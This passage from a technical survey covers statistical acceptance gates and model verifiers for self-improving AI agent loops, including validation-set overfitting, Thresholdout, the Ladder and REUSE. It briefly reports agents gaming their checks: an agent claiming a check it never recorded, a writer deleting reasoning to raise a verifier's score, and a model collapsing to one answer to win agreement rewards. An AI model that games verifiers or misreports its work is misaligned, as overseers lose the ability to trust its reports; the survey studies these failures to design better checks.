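| 7 and 8 | −2.15 | +3.25 |
| 24 and 32 | −5.67 | −1.25 |
| 43 and 61 | −9.50 | −4.25 |

Strong evidence in either direction predicted the outcome well, but weaker evidence predicted little. The one library that narrowly cleared the bound did worse than three that missed it. The test results are also noisy, so a change of 3.25 points (13 questions) in a single run may be noise rather than a real gain that the gate missed.

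The main runs were a weak test of the gate. Of 30 runs that Yang and colleagues traced in detail, 22 passed immediately, seven passed after the loop removed the most harmful tools, and only one was rejected. A proposer this successful would probably have done well under a much simpler rule.

### Subtracting what an unchanged agent does

The same noise affects the final score of a whole run, so Li and colleagues compare each improvement loop with a control loop that makes no edits. They subtract the control's change in score from the edited agent's change and call the result the excess. They count the excess as an improvement only if it is larger than the range of the control's four scores.

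The coding experiments used simplified versions of three editing methods, each run three times with DeepSeek v4 Pro. In seven of the nine runs, the excess (the edited agent's gain minus its control's change) was larger than the control's range. But all three control runs had lost accuracy by the end, which raises every excess. In one run, the edited agent gained 7.5 points while its control lost 7.5, for an excess of 15. Without subtracting the control's change, only three of the nine gains are larger than the range.

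Subtracting the control makes sense if something affected both agents, such as a change in the hosted model. Such an effect is plausible, because the final pass scored lowest in all three control runs, which would happen by chance only about one time in 64. If the passes vary independently, though, subtracting the control only adds its noise to the agent's.

The results for the other models are inconclusive. Only three GLM and MiniMax coding runs with a comparable starting score beat their controls by more than the range. None of the nine DeepSeek runs on the office tasks did.

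Four passes can also understate how much an unchanged agent's scores vary. In one group of office runs, the unchanged agent's scores spanned 7.5 points. Li and colleagues then ran it twice more, and the range grew to 12.5 points.

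## Do validated steps add up to a validated whole?

If every accepted edit truly helps, the whole run helps. Write $J(A_k)$ for the true average score of the agent after step $k$. The gain over $K$ steps is then the sum of the gains at each step:

$$J(A_K)-J(A_0)=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big[J(A_{k+1})-J(A_k)\big].$$

But the gate relies only on validation scores, so any acceptance can be a mistake. PACE allows each useless edit at most a 5% chance of passing. At that rate, a run that independently tests 20 useless edits has about a 64% chance of accepting at least one.

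Performance can also fall partway through a series of edits that yields a net gain. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) therefore also bounds the expected maximum drawdown, the largest fall in true performance from any version to a later one. Its gate allows a small loss per edit, and these losses can add up, so twenty edits that each lose half a point would lower performance by ten points.

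### How a validation set wears out

The 64% figure depends on the proposer writing each edit without any information about the validation tasks. In a loop, this is true only of the first edit, because later edits start from an artifact that the validation results helped to select. SkillOpt gives the editing model even more information by listing rejected edits and their drops in score.

A standard test is valid when the edit was chosen independently of the validation tasks. If earlier results on those tasks shaped the edit, the test can be wrong far more often than its stated error rate, as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*.

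*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine learning competitions that shows how much information scores alone can leak. Suppose a competition has 100 yes/no questions with hidden answers. A competitor submits 100 random answer sheets, keeps those that score at least 50, and combines them by taking their majority answer to each question. By a rough calculation, the combined sheet gets about 70 of the 100 right, but it would do no better than chance on new questions.

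Even with large datasets, steps that each pass validation can add up to a model that only appears to improve. Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples (their term for validation data) with random labels, so no classifier could truly beat 50%. They kept only attributes that correlated with the labels in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier, which scored over 63% on the holdout examples.

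One can bound the risk of error by counting the histories the proposer could have seen. After $k$ decisions to accept or reject, there are at most $2^k$ histories, and each could lead to a different next edit. If the test errs with probability at most $\beta$ on any edit fixed in advance, it errs on the edit the loop reaches with probability at most $2^k\beta$. With $\beta = 5\%$, this bound is useless after five decisions because it exceeds 100%. A gate that rarely accepts reveals less information, since ten decisions with at most one acceptance have only 11 possible histories instead of 1,024. Reporting exact scores on 40 tasks reveals more, because each report can take 41 values instead of two.

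These are worst cases, and in practice reuse often does much less harm. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in 1,785 submissions to a contest on the competition website Kaggle, where 3,600 examples determined the public scores. A model that edits a prompt also has much less control over individual answers than someone who submits answer sheets, so it probably overfits more slowly. But many agent loops have 50 validation tasks or fewer.

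### Fresh tasks or less feedback

The simplest remedy is to draw new validation tasks for every round. This restores independence if the new tasks come from the same source as the old ones. But it requires many tasks (200 rounds with 40 tasks each use 8,000), and it doesn't solve the problem of repeated testing.

Dwork and colleagues' *reusable holdout* keeps one set but restricts access to it. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, handles each request for a score like this:

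1. It computes the average score on the training data and on the holdout data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, with some random noise added, it returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the scores roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

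In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. The number of requests it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, but only if the analyst rarely overfits. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes this limit and describes a simpler approach, in which a scientist explores on one dataset and uses the holdout only to confirm findings before publication. A test set serves the same purpose in an improvement loop.

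Thresholdout doesn't suit small sets of agent tasks. For 100 requests, a budget of five, and answers within ten points of the truth with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about seven million holdout examples. Dwork and colleagues say that their constants are not meant for direct use, and their experiments used a threshold of four points with 10,000 examples. But with 40 tasks, the score of an agent that solves half of them has a standard error of eight points, so noise alone would often exceed that four-point threshold.

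Blum and Hardt's *Ladder* is closer to the gates in existing loops. It publishes a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. The score can rise only a limited number of times, so the competitor learns little. With $k$ submissions and $n$ examples, the error in the published best score is at most of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. The error of ordinary scoring grows as $\sqrt{k/n}$ under the attack with random answer sheets.

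A version that needs no tuning sets the margin at one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. Blum and Hardt call this significance test heuristic because it does not account for adaptive choices or repeated tests. On the Kaggle data, this version produced almost the same rankings as the original scoring. SkillOpt could adopt the idea by requiring a margin and withholding the scores of rejected edits, but its editing model would then lose feedback it might need.

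The Ladder's guarantee covers the best score so far, not each accepted change. It also weakens when a competitor has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts and increases roughly eightfold when the allowed error halves. Several improvement loops that share a validation set and exchange results would have the same problem.

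### One error budget for a whole run

Another approach is to limit the chance of any error in the run to, say, 5%, and divide that among the tests. Bonferroni's correction divides it equally, so each of 100 tests gets 0.05%. If the number of tests is unknown, the shares can shrink quickly enough that their sum never exceeds 5%. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) does this for an unlimited series of edits, but states that it has no proof of safety for a proposer that adapts to earlier results.

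Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, close that gap with a gate called REUSE. The proposer learns only whether each edit passed. REUSE then divides the budget among all the histories that could have led to the current test. In round $t$, after $p$ acceptances and with $K$ candidates per round, each comparison gets

$$\delta_{t,p}=\frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}}.$$

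If the assumptions hold, every edit accepted in the run is a real improvement with probability at least $1-\alpha$. But the number of wins an edit needs rises quickly over the run. Suppose $\alpha = 0.05$, there is one candidate per round, and half of each share goes to the paired test (the other half goes to a lower bound on the size of the gain). An edit with no losses needs eight wins in the first round. In round 20, after three acceptances, it needs 29, which is a gain of 72.5 percentage points on a validation set of 40 tasks.

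Sun and colleagues tested REUSE where evaluation takes little compute. A small language model spent 200 rounds editing a program that classifies forest cover, with up to eight candidates per round. They ran every gate 30 times and checked each accepted edit on 50,000 separate examples. These are the results with 2,000 validation examples:

| Gate | Final gain (points) | Edits accepted per run | False edits, all runs |
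|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 |
| Paired test at 0.05 | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 |
| Bonferroni | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 |

REUSE made no false acceptances, but the greedy gate reached the same final accuracy. The greedy gate's validation score overstated its gain by only 0.43 points after 200 rounds, so reusing the validation data did little damage here. The experiment also can't show that the correction for adaptive edits was necessary, because Bonferroni lacks it and made no false acceptances either. With eight candidates per round, the formula makes REUSE stricter than Bonferroni once REUSE has accepted an edit. REUSE's higher final gain must therefore come from something else, perhaps its easier tests in the first few rounds.

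### Gains on failed tasks against losses on solved ones

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, ask what a gate must establish at each step for the gains to accumulate. They divide the agent's tasks into those it fails and those it solves. Results vary between runs, so a task the agent solves in 70% of runs counts as 70% solved and 30% failed.

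Let $Z$ be the overall failure rate. Let $L$ be the amount that changes on failed tasks add to the overall score, which is $Z$ times the mean gain on those tasks. Let $D$ be the mean absolute change on solved tasks. If $D$ is at most $\delta$, then

$$J(\text{new})-J(\text{old})\ \ge\ L-(1-Z)\delta.$$

The last term is the worst case, in which every change on a solved task is a loss. An edit is therefore safe to adopt if $L>(1-Z)\delta$.

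Suppose the agent fails 40% of tasks and $\delta = 0.05$. The possible loss is $0.6 \times 0.05 = 0.03$, so the failed tasks must add more than 0.03 to the overall score. Since they are 40% of all tasks, their mean gain must exceed $0.03/0.4 = 0.075$, or 7.5 percentage points.

A real gate has only estimates (marked with hats), each with a margin of error $\varepsilon$. The *Two-Gate rule* accepts an edit if $\hat L\ge\tau$ and $\hat D\le\delta$, with the threshold $\tau$ high enough that

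$$\Delta=\tau-\varepsilon_L-(1-\hat Z+\varepsilon_Z)(\delta+\varepsilon_D)>0.$$

$\Delta$ is the certified gain. If the chances of error at each step sum to at most 5%, then with probability at least 95% the total true gain is at least the sum of the certified gains. For example, if each of ten steps has a 0.5% chance of error, and the gate accepts four edits with a certified gain of one point each, then the final agent is at least four points better than the first, with 95% confidence. The steps need not be independent, because the proof only adds up their chances of error.

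The margins of error make the rule extremely hard to meet. To illustrate their theory, Cai and colleagues assume 1,000 failed tasks, 2,000 reference tasks, and 20,000 runs of each version on every task they evaluate. In the example above, that comes to about 88 million runs. Even then, their formulas raise the required gain on failed tasks from 7.5 points to about 58. The bounds are loose because they have to hold for any pattern of scores, and a practical gate would need tighter ones.

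### The ceiling

Suppose the agent solves 96% of its tasks and $\delta$ is still 0.05. An edit that fixed every remaining failure would add four points, but the rule has to allow for a loss of $0.96\times0.05$, or 4.8 points, so it rejects even that edit. With exact measurements, the rule rejects every edit once the agent solves more than about 95% of pass-or-fail tasks. With the sampling plan above, that threshold is at most about 85%.

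Lowering $\delta$ raises the ceiling, but noise makes a low $\delta$ hard to meet. If an unchanged agent solves certain tasks half the time, and the gate compares two sets of three runs on each task, the average absolute difference is 31 percentage points, because random gains and losses both count as change.

Cai and colleagues offer a second rule, Measured-margin, which subtracts the losses estimated for the particular edit instead of the maximum allowed. An edit that breaks nothing can then pass above the Two-Gate rule's ceiling, if there are enough runs to show this. So the ceiling came from the Two-Gate rule, and the agent could still improve.

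Smaller gains still take more runs to certify. Suppose a gate requires eight wins and edits break nothing. An edit that fixes 10% of tasks will need about 80 tasks to produce eight wins, but one that fixes 1% will need about 800, or 1,600 runs, since both versions run on every task.

Cai and colleagues prove that no gate can avoid this kind of growth in the worst case. Let $u$ be the gap between the agent's score and a perfect one. They construct two edits that are hard to tell apart, one that gains $u/2$ and one that loses $u/2$. Any gate that accepts the good edit at least half the time, and the bad one at most an eighth of the time, needs on average at least

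$$\frac{Z}{10u}$$

runs of the edited agent when the edit is bad. With $Z = 0.4$, the minimum is one run when the gap is four points and ten when it is 0.4 points. The numbers are too small to help anyone plan an evaluation, but they double each time the gap halves. The proof also requires $u\le Z/2$, so the agent must earn partial credit on tasks marked as failures, which rules out plain pass/fail scoring. The sampling plan that Cai and colleagues prove sufficient for Measured-margin grows much faster, by roughly 16 times when the gap halves.

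### What has to stay fixed

The sum of certified gains applies to the tasks that the validation set represents. If the mix of tasks changes, Cai and colleagues subtract the size of each change from the guarantee. A shift of one percentage point at each of ten steps could reduce the guarantee by up to ten points, more than the four certified in the example. Users may also bring different tasks because the agent has improved. The gate would need an upper bound on that effect before adopting the edit, so data collected afterwards would come too late.

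The reward also has to be accurate. If it is within 0.02 of the true value for every output, the guarantee for the whole run falls by 0.04, regardless of the number of steps. This reduction is small, but the 0.02 limit has to hold for every output, including any that a proposer finds by exploiting the reward.

The theory also requires fresh data, which is mostly how it deals with adaptive reuse. Cai and colleagues collect new records after each acceptance, because the old ones show which tasks the previous agent failed and have already helped select the new one. After a rejection, they allow the same sample to be reused only if it still meets the conditions for independence, which is doubtful if the proposer has learned why its edit failed.

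Even if all this holds, the guarantee applies only to averages. With $\delta = 0.05$, an edit could break every task in a category that makes up 5% of the solved tasks and still meet the limit on change.

### When a loop stops accepting edits

A loop can stall because no better version exists, because the proposer doesn't find one, or because the gate lacks the evidence to accept it. The record of accepted edits looks the same in all three cases. Early success doesn't show whether a loop will keep improving, either. Cai and colleagues construct two cases with the same first agent and the same successful first edit, but only one of the agents ever improves again.

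To separate these causes, they generated 288 edits to a harness for data science programming problems and ran every valid one on extra tasks, including those that the gate had rejected. An edit met the target if failed tasks contributed at least five points and the mean change on solved tasks was at most 50 points. On the extra tasks, 95 of the 288 edits appeared to meet the target, but the gate had accepted only two. The 95 is a rough count because it comes from three runs per task. Meeting the target also guarantees an overall gain only if the agent fails more than 90% of its tasks.

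One rejected edit has stronger support. On the original 48 validation tasks, its estimated contribution was 14.6 points, but the lower confidence bound was 3.8, short of the required 5. Further runs on the 56 extra tasks showed, with 95% confidence, an overall gain of at least 5.6 points. The edit was a real improvement on the extra tasks, but the gate had rejected it because 48 validation tasks were too few to prove it.

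## What can verify an edit when there is no answer key?

The gates described so far compared scores on tasks with known answers or automatic tests. A prompt for writing condolence letters has no correct output to compare against, and nobody has written tests for most office work. A loop that edits prompts for these tasks needs another kind of verifier, usually a model.

Most evidence about model verifiers comes from having them judge answers. Judging an edit, as the Notary did, is harder because the verifier has to predict how a model will behave on tasks it hasn't attempted.

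### When judging is easier than producing

It takes a minute to check a completed sudoku and much longer to solve one. A model may likewise recognise a good answer that it rarely writes itself. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the resulting advantage the *generation-verification gap*. It is the rise in true quality when a model filters its own outputs using its own judgments. If the verifier simply accepts or rejects, and $u(y)$ is the true quality of output $y$, then

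$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}[u(y)\mid \text{accepted}] - \mathbb{E}[u(y)].$$

Suppose a model writes 100 answers, 60 of them right, and then accepts 45 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. Of the 55 accepted answers, 82% are right, compared with 60% of all 100, so the gap is 22 percentage points. If it had accepted half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, the gap would be zero.

Song and colleagues found that the gap tends to grow with the computation used to train the model, at least for some ways of verifying. But on factual questions, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it, they found little or no gap.

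Some properties of an edit are easy to check, like a sudoku solution. To see whether a shorter skill file has lost a rule, a model only has to compare two texts. It is harder to check whether a new rule will make an agent more reliable. That is more like checking the answer to a factual question, since a model that could tell reliably would probably have proposed better rules to begin with.

### Models that check their own answers

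Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to review their own answers and try again without outside feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. Some earlier studies reported gains, but they used the answer key to stop the review as soon as an answer was right, so the model could not change a correct answer to a wrong one.

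In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, one of the newer reasoning models that often recheck their steps as they work, on problems it usually fails. One copy of the model wrote a solution, and another accepted it or rejected it with feedback. After a rejection, the first copy tried again, for up to 20 rounds. On math problems, accuracy soon stopped rising, although the verifier's scores kept rising. On the hardest science questions, accuracy was 1.5% without verification and 2.1% with it. On a slightly easier set, it was 11.5% without verification and 11.4% with it. These results may not carry over to problems the model can usually solve.

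Stronger models seem to benefit more from their own judgment. In *Verifier—Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a fixed model judge each draft and guide one revision. A larger model compared answers written with this feedback to answers written without it, and a score of 50% means no difference. With Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.8-27B as writers, the answers with feedback averaged 48.0% and 46.9% over six benchmarks. With GPT-5.4 as both writer and verifier model, they scored 54.5% on one benchmark and 56.6% on another. So the 2023 result no longer holds for every model, though these gains are modest and were measured by another model's preferences.

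### Shared mistakes

Two checks are worth less than they seem if they tend to fail on the same cases, which is called *correlated error*. Suppose each of two verifiers misses a share $m$ of bad edits, and their misses have correlation $\rho$. Both miss the same bad edit with probability

$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m).$$

If two verifiers each miss 20% of bad edits and their errors are independent, 4% of bad edits pass both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 12% pass both. With a correlation of 1, 20% pass, the same as with one verifier.

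The same problem arises between a proposer and a verifier. If a model misreads the record of a failed task and writes a false diagnosis, a copy of that model will probably misread it the same way. A different model can still miss the same error, as when both models that wrote GEPA's edits missed the reversed output fields.

Verifiers can also rely on the same misleading evidence. *Veritas*, whose harness writes verifiers for agent tasks, gives an example from a simulated bank, where the agent had to verify a customer's identity and record the check. In one altered run, the record was missing but the conversation still contained the customer's date of birth. A verifier written by a general coding agent accepted the run because of the conversation. The verifier from Veritas rejected it because the bank's database had no record of the check. An agent can easily write that it has done something,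 so Veritas gives precedence to the state of the environment over the agent's account wherever both are available.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained models on math problems without using the correct answers, rewarding attempts only for matching the majority answer among the model's own attempts. At first, accuracy rose about as much as it did when training used the correct answers. With longer training it collapsed, because the model had learned to give the same answer to every problem, which guarantees agreement. That experiment changed the model's weights. A loop that keeps prompt edits when they make the model's answers agree more could drift the same way, though probably more slowly.

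### Training a better verifier

A model that can't find the flaw in a wrong solution can often find it by comparing the solution with a correct one. Wu and Raghunathan used this to train a verifier. They showed one copy of the model the reference solution and had it criticise an attempt. They then trained a second copy to give the same criticism without seeing the reference, and also rewarded it for correct verdicts. After training, the verifier works without reference solutions.

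With the trained verifier, accuracy rose to 21.0% on the hardest science questions and 42.4% on the slightly easier set. The gains in math were smaller. On the easier of the two math sets, accuracy after the final round was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with the untrained one. Rewarding correct verdicts alone helped only slightly, so learning to locate the error seems to matter.

Wu and Raghunathan also tested the feedback separately from the verdicts by replacing every verdict with the true one and varying only the written comments. The untrained model's comments added 5.2 percentage points on the easier math set compared with a bare statement that the solution seemed wrong, and the trained verifier's comments added another 3.2. So even the untrained model's comments helped when the verdicts were correct.

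The solution writer had stopped improving under ordinary training. Training it further with the verifier in the loop raised the accuracy of its first attempts, made with no verifier present, from 36.7% to 47.7% on the easier math set and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the harder one. But most of this gain didn't depend on the trained verifier. In a separate comparison, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8% when the writer used its own untrained feedback, and to 31.2% with the trained verifier. The gap was wider after 20 rounds of revision, when accuracy was 39.4% with the writer's own feedback and 43.3% with the trained verifier.

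All of this training used problems with known answers, so the method still needs an answer key, but at an earlier stage. One could train a verifier of edits the same way by showing the teacher the results of long test runs instead of a reference solution. This would require many edits whose effects are already known.

### A verifier that changes with the agent

A fixed verifier can become less useful as the agent improves, because the remaining mistakes are of a different kind. Xu and colleagues' method, UCoE, therefore revises the verifier during use, without training any model. The verifier is a small program that uses a model to score each answer from 0 to 1 on criteria such as correctness and completeness, then combines the scores with a formula. It finds the weakest criterion in a draft, suggests one repair and decides whether the revision replaces the draft. If the revision is kept,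 the loop may also store a general lesson for later tasks.

To test a verifier without an answer key, UCoE takes an ordinary answer and damages a copy of it in one specific way. It may remove the two sentences with the most information, insert an unsupported claim, or add an irrelevant passage. The verifier passes a pair if it scores the original clearly higher, and a tie counts as a failure. If $p_j$ is the share of pairs it passes for damage of type $j$, its *driving capacity* is

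$$\tfrac14 \min_j\,(2p_j-1),$$

with negative values counted as zero. The minimum prevents strength on one type from hiding a weakness on another. A verifier that passes 95%, 95% and 55% of three types has a higher average than one that passes 80% of each, but UCoE prefers the second.

At set points, a model proposes a new verifier based on the current one and a summary of recent tasks. The new verifier replaces the old one only if it meets three conditions:

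- It does better on its weakest type of damage than the old one does on its own weakest type.
- On separate pairs, it wins more comparisons with the old verifier than it loses.
- Its success rate on those separate pairs doesn't fall by more than five percentage points for any type.

In a run on general user requests, correctness was the weakest criterion in 111 of the first 128 drafts, and the new verifier's formula gave it much more weight. An answer with a correctness score of 0 and full marks on everything else scored 0.75 under the old formula and 0.18 under the new one. At the next checkpoint, the proposed verifier failed the first condition, so the loop kept the verifier it already had.

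This is still close to a greedy rule. The first condition typically uses 24 pairs per type of damage, so one pair shifts a success rate by about four points. Xu and colleagues derive an error bound that could certify an improvement, but the rule doesn't use it, and they acknowledge that it is not very informative with samples this small. Updating the verifier raised preference over unaided answers from 56.6% to 58.3%. The 95% interval for the second figure is 57.0% to 59.8%, so the benefit of updating is uncertain. When UCoE stored lessons but didn't repair the current answer, preference was only 50.8%. Most of the gain therefore came from repairing individual answers rather than from the edits that persisted.

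Xu and colleagues also used an independent critic to score the revisions in a writing benchmark. The critic, a model that UCoE had never used, compared each revision with its draft on a ten-point scale.

| Writer | Verifier's decision | Better | Worse | Tied | Mean change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Accepted | 99 | 33 | 26 | +0.228 |
| Qwen3-8B | Rejected | 132 | 123 | 54 | −0.171 |
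| Qwen3.8-27B | Accepted | 54 | 17 | 24 | +0.187 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Rejected | 143 | 129 | 103 | −0.036 |

If ties count as half, the critic preferred about 70% of the accepted revisions to their drafts, and 52% of the rejected ones. If ties don't count as half, 63% of the smaller writer's accepted revisions and 57% of the larger writer's were better than their drafts. The verifier also rejected more than half of the smaller writer's helpful revisions and nearly three quarters of the larger writer's.

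The verifier was useful mainly because it blocked revisions that did serious damage. For the smaller writer, the revisions it accepted added about 36 points in total, while accepting every revision would have lost about 17. Accepting everything would have been better only by a simple count, with 75 more improvements than setbacks, compared with 66 for the verifier's choices.

The audit covered revised answers, so it doesn't measure how well the verifier judged the stored lessons. The same verifier diagnoses the problem, accepts the repair and allows the lesson to be stored, so a single mistake can affect all three steps. In one case, the verifier objected to a correct step in a derivation. The writer responded by deleting everything but the final answer, and the verifier accepted the new version because its correctness score went up.

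### Writing tests where none exist

When a task has no tests, a model can sometimes write them. Veritas does this from the task description and the starting state of the environment, without seeing a solution or any attempt. One science task asks for a program that locates damage in a metal plate from ultrasonic signals. The environment contains only signals from a healthy plate and a placeholder program that always returns the plate's centre. A verifier written by a general coding agent checked only that the output was a valid position, so the placeholder passed. Veritas's verifier altered the signals to imitate damage at three points it had chosen and checked whether the program found them, and the placeholder failed at the first point.

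Veritas compares its verdicts with official ones using Cohen's $\kappa$, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On each of four benchmarks with the model GLM-5.2, its verifiers beat those of seven general harnesses, with scores from 0.47 to 0.79. The lead over the best rival was 0.03 to 0.08, but two runs of one rival differed by 0.083, so a rerun could change the ranking. With GPT-5.6-sol as the model, OpenAI's harness did better than Veritas on all three benchmarks with enough data to compare.

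The main weakness of the generated verifiers is that they are too strict. On a set of command-line tasks, they rejected 97% of attempts that did nothing, but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. In an improvement loop, a verifier like this would reject many good edits. Nobody has yet run these verifiers in such a loop, which is the paper's stated next step.

Veritas's own improvement loop had an answer key, the official verdicts. It kept four edits, all from the first 25 of its 32 rounds. The first two needed only a positive average change, no loss on any benchmark and no failed regression check. The other two applied to one benchmark each, and their gains had to exceed that benchmark's noise and hold up on a second run. For the last seven rounds, the researchers fixed a significance test in advance, and no edit passed. It isn't known whether the first two would have passed it. The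 rule that the environment's state overrules the agent's account was added after the loop, so it didn't have to pass any of these tests.

Outside documents can also supply facts for tests. In *OPENSKILL*, Yan, Song and colleagues (2026) study what they call *open-world self-evolution*, in which an agent starts with a task description and its environment and must build its own skills and tests. Their system searches documentation, code repositories and the web. It writes a skill from some of what it finds and bases tests on other findings, such as the number of rows in a public dataset or the documented output format of a function. A separate model session writes the tests, and the system revises the skill up to three times if any fail. The benchmark's real tests stay hidden until the end.

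On a benchmark of tasks that depend on skills, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 25.5% with no skill, 34.7% with the best competing method, 43.6% with OpenSkill and 44.5% with human-written skills. None of the competing methods could search for outside information, so the comparison doesn't show how much OpenSkill's tests contributed. Yan and colleagues also report that these tests covered 88.9% of what the hidden tests were meant to check, but a test can address the right requirement and still check for the wrong result. OpenSkill also has no acceptance gate. It edits the skill in place and uses the last version, even if an earlier one passed more tests.

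### Comparing a text before and after

Verification is easier for a model when it can compare an edit with the original text. *DataOrchestra* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cleans web text that will later train language models. When it prepares examples for the model that plans the cleaning, it uses another model to compare each passage with its rewrite and check whether the rewrite has removed the visible clutter, lost information or added false facts. If the rewrite fails, the verifier writes a corrective instruction and the rewriting model tries again, up to five times. If it keeps failing, or if the text barely changes, the system drops that rewriting step from the plan.

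The same kind of comparison would suit an edit meant to shorten a prompt without changing its meaning, but it can't show whether the original was right or whether the new version works better. In Huang and colleagues' results, for example, ReWire, a rival method that expands text freely, lost information and added errors more often, yet models trained on its output did better on some tests of knowledge.

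Qwen3-235B checked the rewrites used to prepare the planner and also judged the faithfulness of the final rewrites. If it overlooks some kind of factual error, both the system and its evaluation will miss that error. The gains of the models trained on the cleaned text are more independent evidence, because they were measured on benchmarks with known answers.

### Testing the verifier

A verifier needs its own test cases, including good edits as well as bad ones. Veritas's audit of official verifiers shows how to build them. The reference solution must pass, and so must a harmless variation of it. An attempt that does nothing must fail, as must a near miss, such as the reference solution with one step removed. The auditors also delete one of the verifier's checks at a time to see whether any test case exposes the gap, and they run everything three times.

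Suppose a long test has shown that the line about adding a fraction helps in the arithmetic prompt. The verifier should accept this line and a faithful paraphrase of it. It should reject the version with "subtract" and a version that cites a failure that never happened.

Even established verifiers fail such tests. On 33 of 146 customer-service tasks in one benchmark, the official verifier rejected an empty attempt but accepted at least one near miss. On another 23, an agent could get full marks by doing nothing. In a different benchmark, a model judge changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks when it received the same input twice, even at temperature 0. It also rejected 47 correct answers after a change of wording.

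The two error rates should be reported separately, because their effect depends on how often the proposer is right. If a share $\pi$ of proposed edits are good, and the verifier accepts a share $s$ of good edits and $f$ of bad ones, then

$$\Pr(\text{good}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}.$$

On the command-line tasks, Veritas's verifiers accept about 45% of good edits and about 11% of bad ones. At those rates, if half of all proposals are good, 80% of the accepted edits are good. If only one in ten proposals is good, 31% of the accepted edits are. A test set with equal numbers of good and bad edits would therefore make a verifier look much more reliable than it is with a weak proposer.

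The number of test cases also matters. A verifier that rejects all 20 different bad edits in a test could still accept up to 14% of such edits, at 95% confidence.

Artificial test cases may also be easier than real edits. Xu and colleagues found some evidence that success carries over. In two story-writing runs, verifiers that did better on damaged copies also chose better between real drafts and revisions, by 10.2 and 4.7 percentage points. But real edits can go wrong in ways the test set doesn't cover, so it makes sense to check a random sample of the verifier's real decisions with people or a long test run. The sample has to include rejected edits to show how many improvements the loop has thrown away. The check also needs repeating when the proposer or the artifact changes substantially, because error rates measured on early edits may not apply to later ones.

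## Does a verification stage improve the final result?

Designers of improvement loops often credit the verifier with gains that belong to the whole loop. To measure what the verifier adds, one has to run the loop with and without it and keep everything else the same:

- Both versions use the same proposer and start from the same artifact.
- Both have the same total budget. A gate takes many agent runs, and a loop without one could use those runs to study more failures or try more edits.
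- Only the acceptance rule differs.
- The final scores come from tasks that neither version has used.
- The whole loop runs several times, because one lucky edit early on affects every later proposal. Scoring one finished agent five times doesn't measure this.

None of the experiments below meets all five conditions. The PACE and SAGE experiments come close, but they compare strict gates with a greedy one, so they don't show what a gate adds to a loop that has none.

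### Taking the gate away

*Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026) reports the most direct test. Its loop, RSEA, edits a text with three parts: a short strategy, a list of skills and a playbook of procedures that have worked. In each generation, the agent attempts some training tasks, the same model rewrites all three parts, and the agent tries the new text on separate validation tasks. RSEA returns the version with the best validation score, or no text if no version beat the unedited agent.

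For comparison, Nguyen and colleagues removed the validation tasks and chose the best version by its score on the training tasks. They used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on ALFWorld's simulated household tasks.

| Version | Score on the tasks used to choose it | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited agent | – | 63.6% |
| Chosen on training tasks | 100% | 66.7% |
| Chosen on validation tasks | not reported | 67.3% |

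Nguyen and colleagues call the fall from 100% to 66.7% severe overfitting. The training score was a very poor guide to how well the agent would do on new tasks, but the agent scored only 0.6 points lower than the one chosen on validation tasks. That gap is probably a single attempt, because the percentages fit 108 and 109 successes in 162 attempts, the number of attempts in another of the paper's ablations (experiments that remove one part of a system). The unedited agent's score also differed by 0.6 points between the two ablations, at 63.6% here and 64.2% in the other.

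The version without validation tasks still chose its best text, so the experiment compares two ways of choosing, not a loop with a gate and a loop without one. The two methods worked about equally well on these tasks.

A much larger gap separates RSEA from Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method that rewrites a page of notes while working through the test tasks and never checks the notes on other tasks. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Dynamic Cheatsheet scored 0.136, while RSEA rejected every edit and returned the unedited agent, which scored 0.429. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to the gate, but the two methods also differ in what they write and when. On ALFWorld, Dynamic Cheatsheet scored slightly higher than RSEA (70.7% against 69.3%), a difference that could easily be chance.

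A method can also do well without a gate. Agent Workflow Memory, which extracts procedures from successful attempts and adds them without a check, had the best score on WebShop (0.460). It also did best on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, scoring 51.7% compared with 41.7% for the unedited agent. RSEA's gate accepted edits that raised its validation score on τ-bench from 20% to 36%, but with those edits it solved one fewer of the 60 test tasks than the unedited agent.

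### Taking it apart

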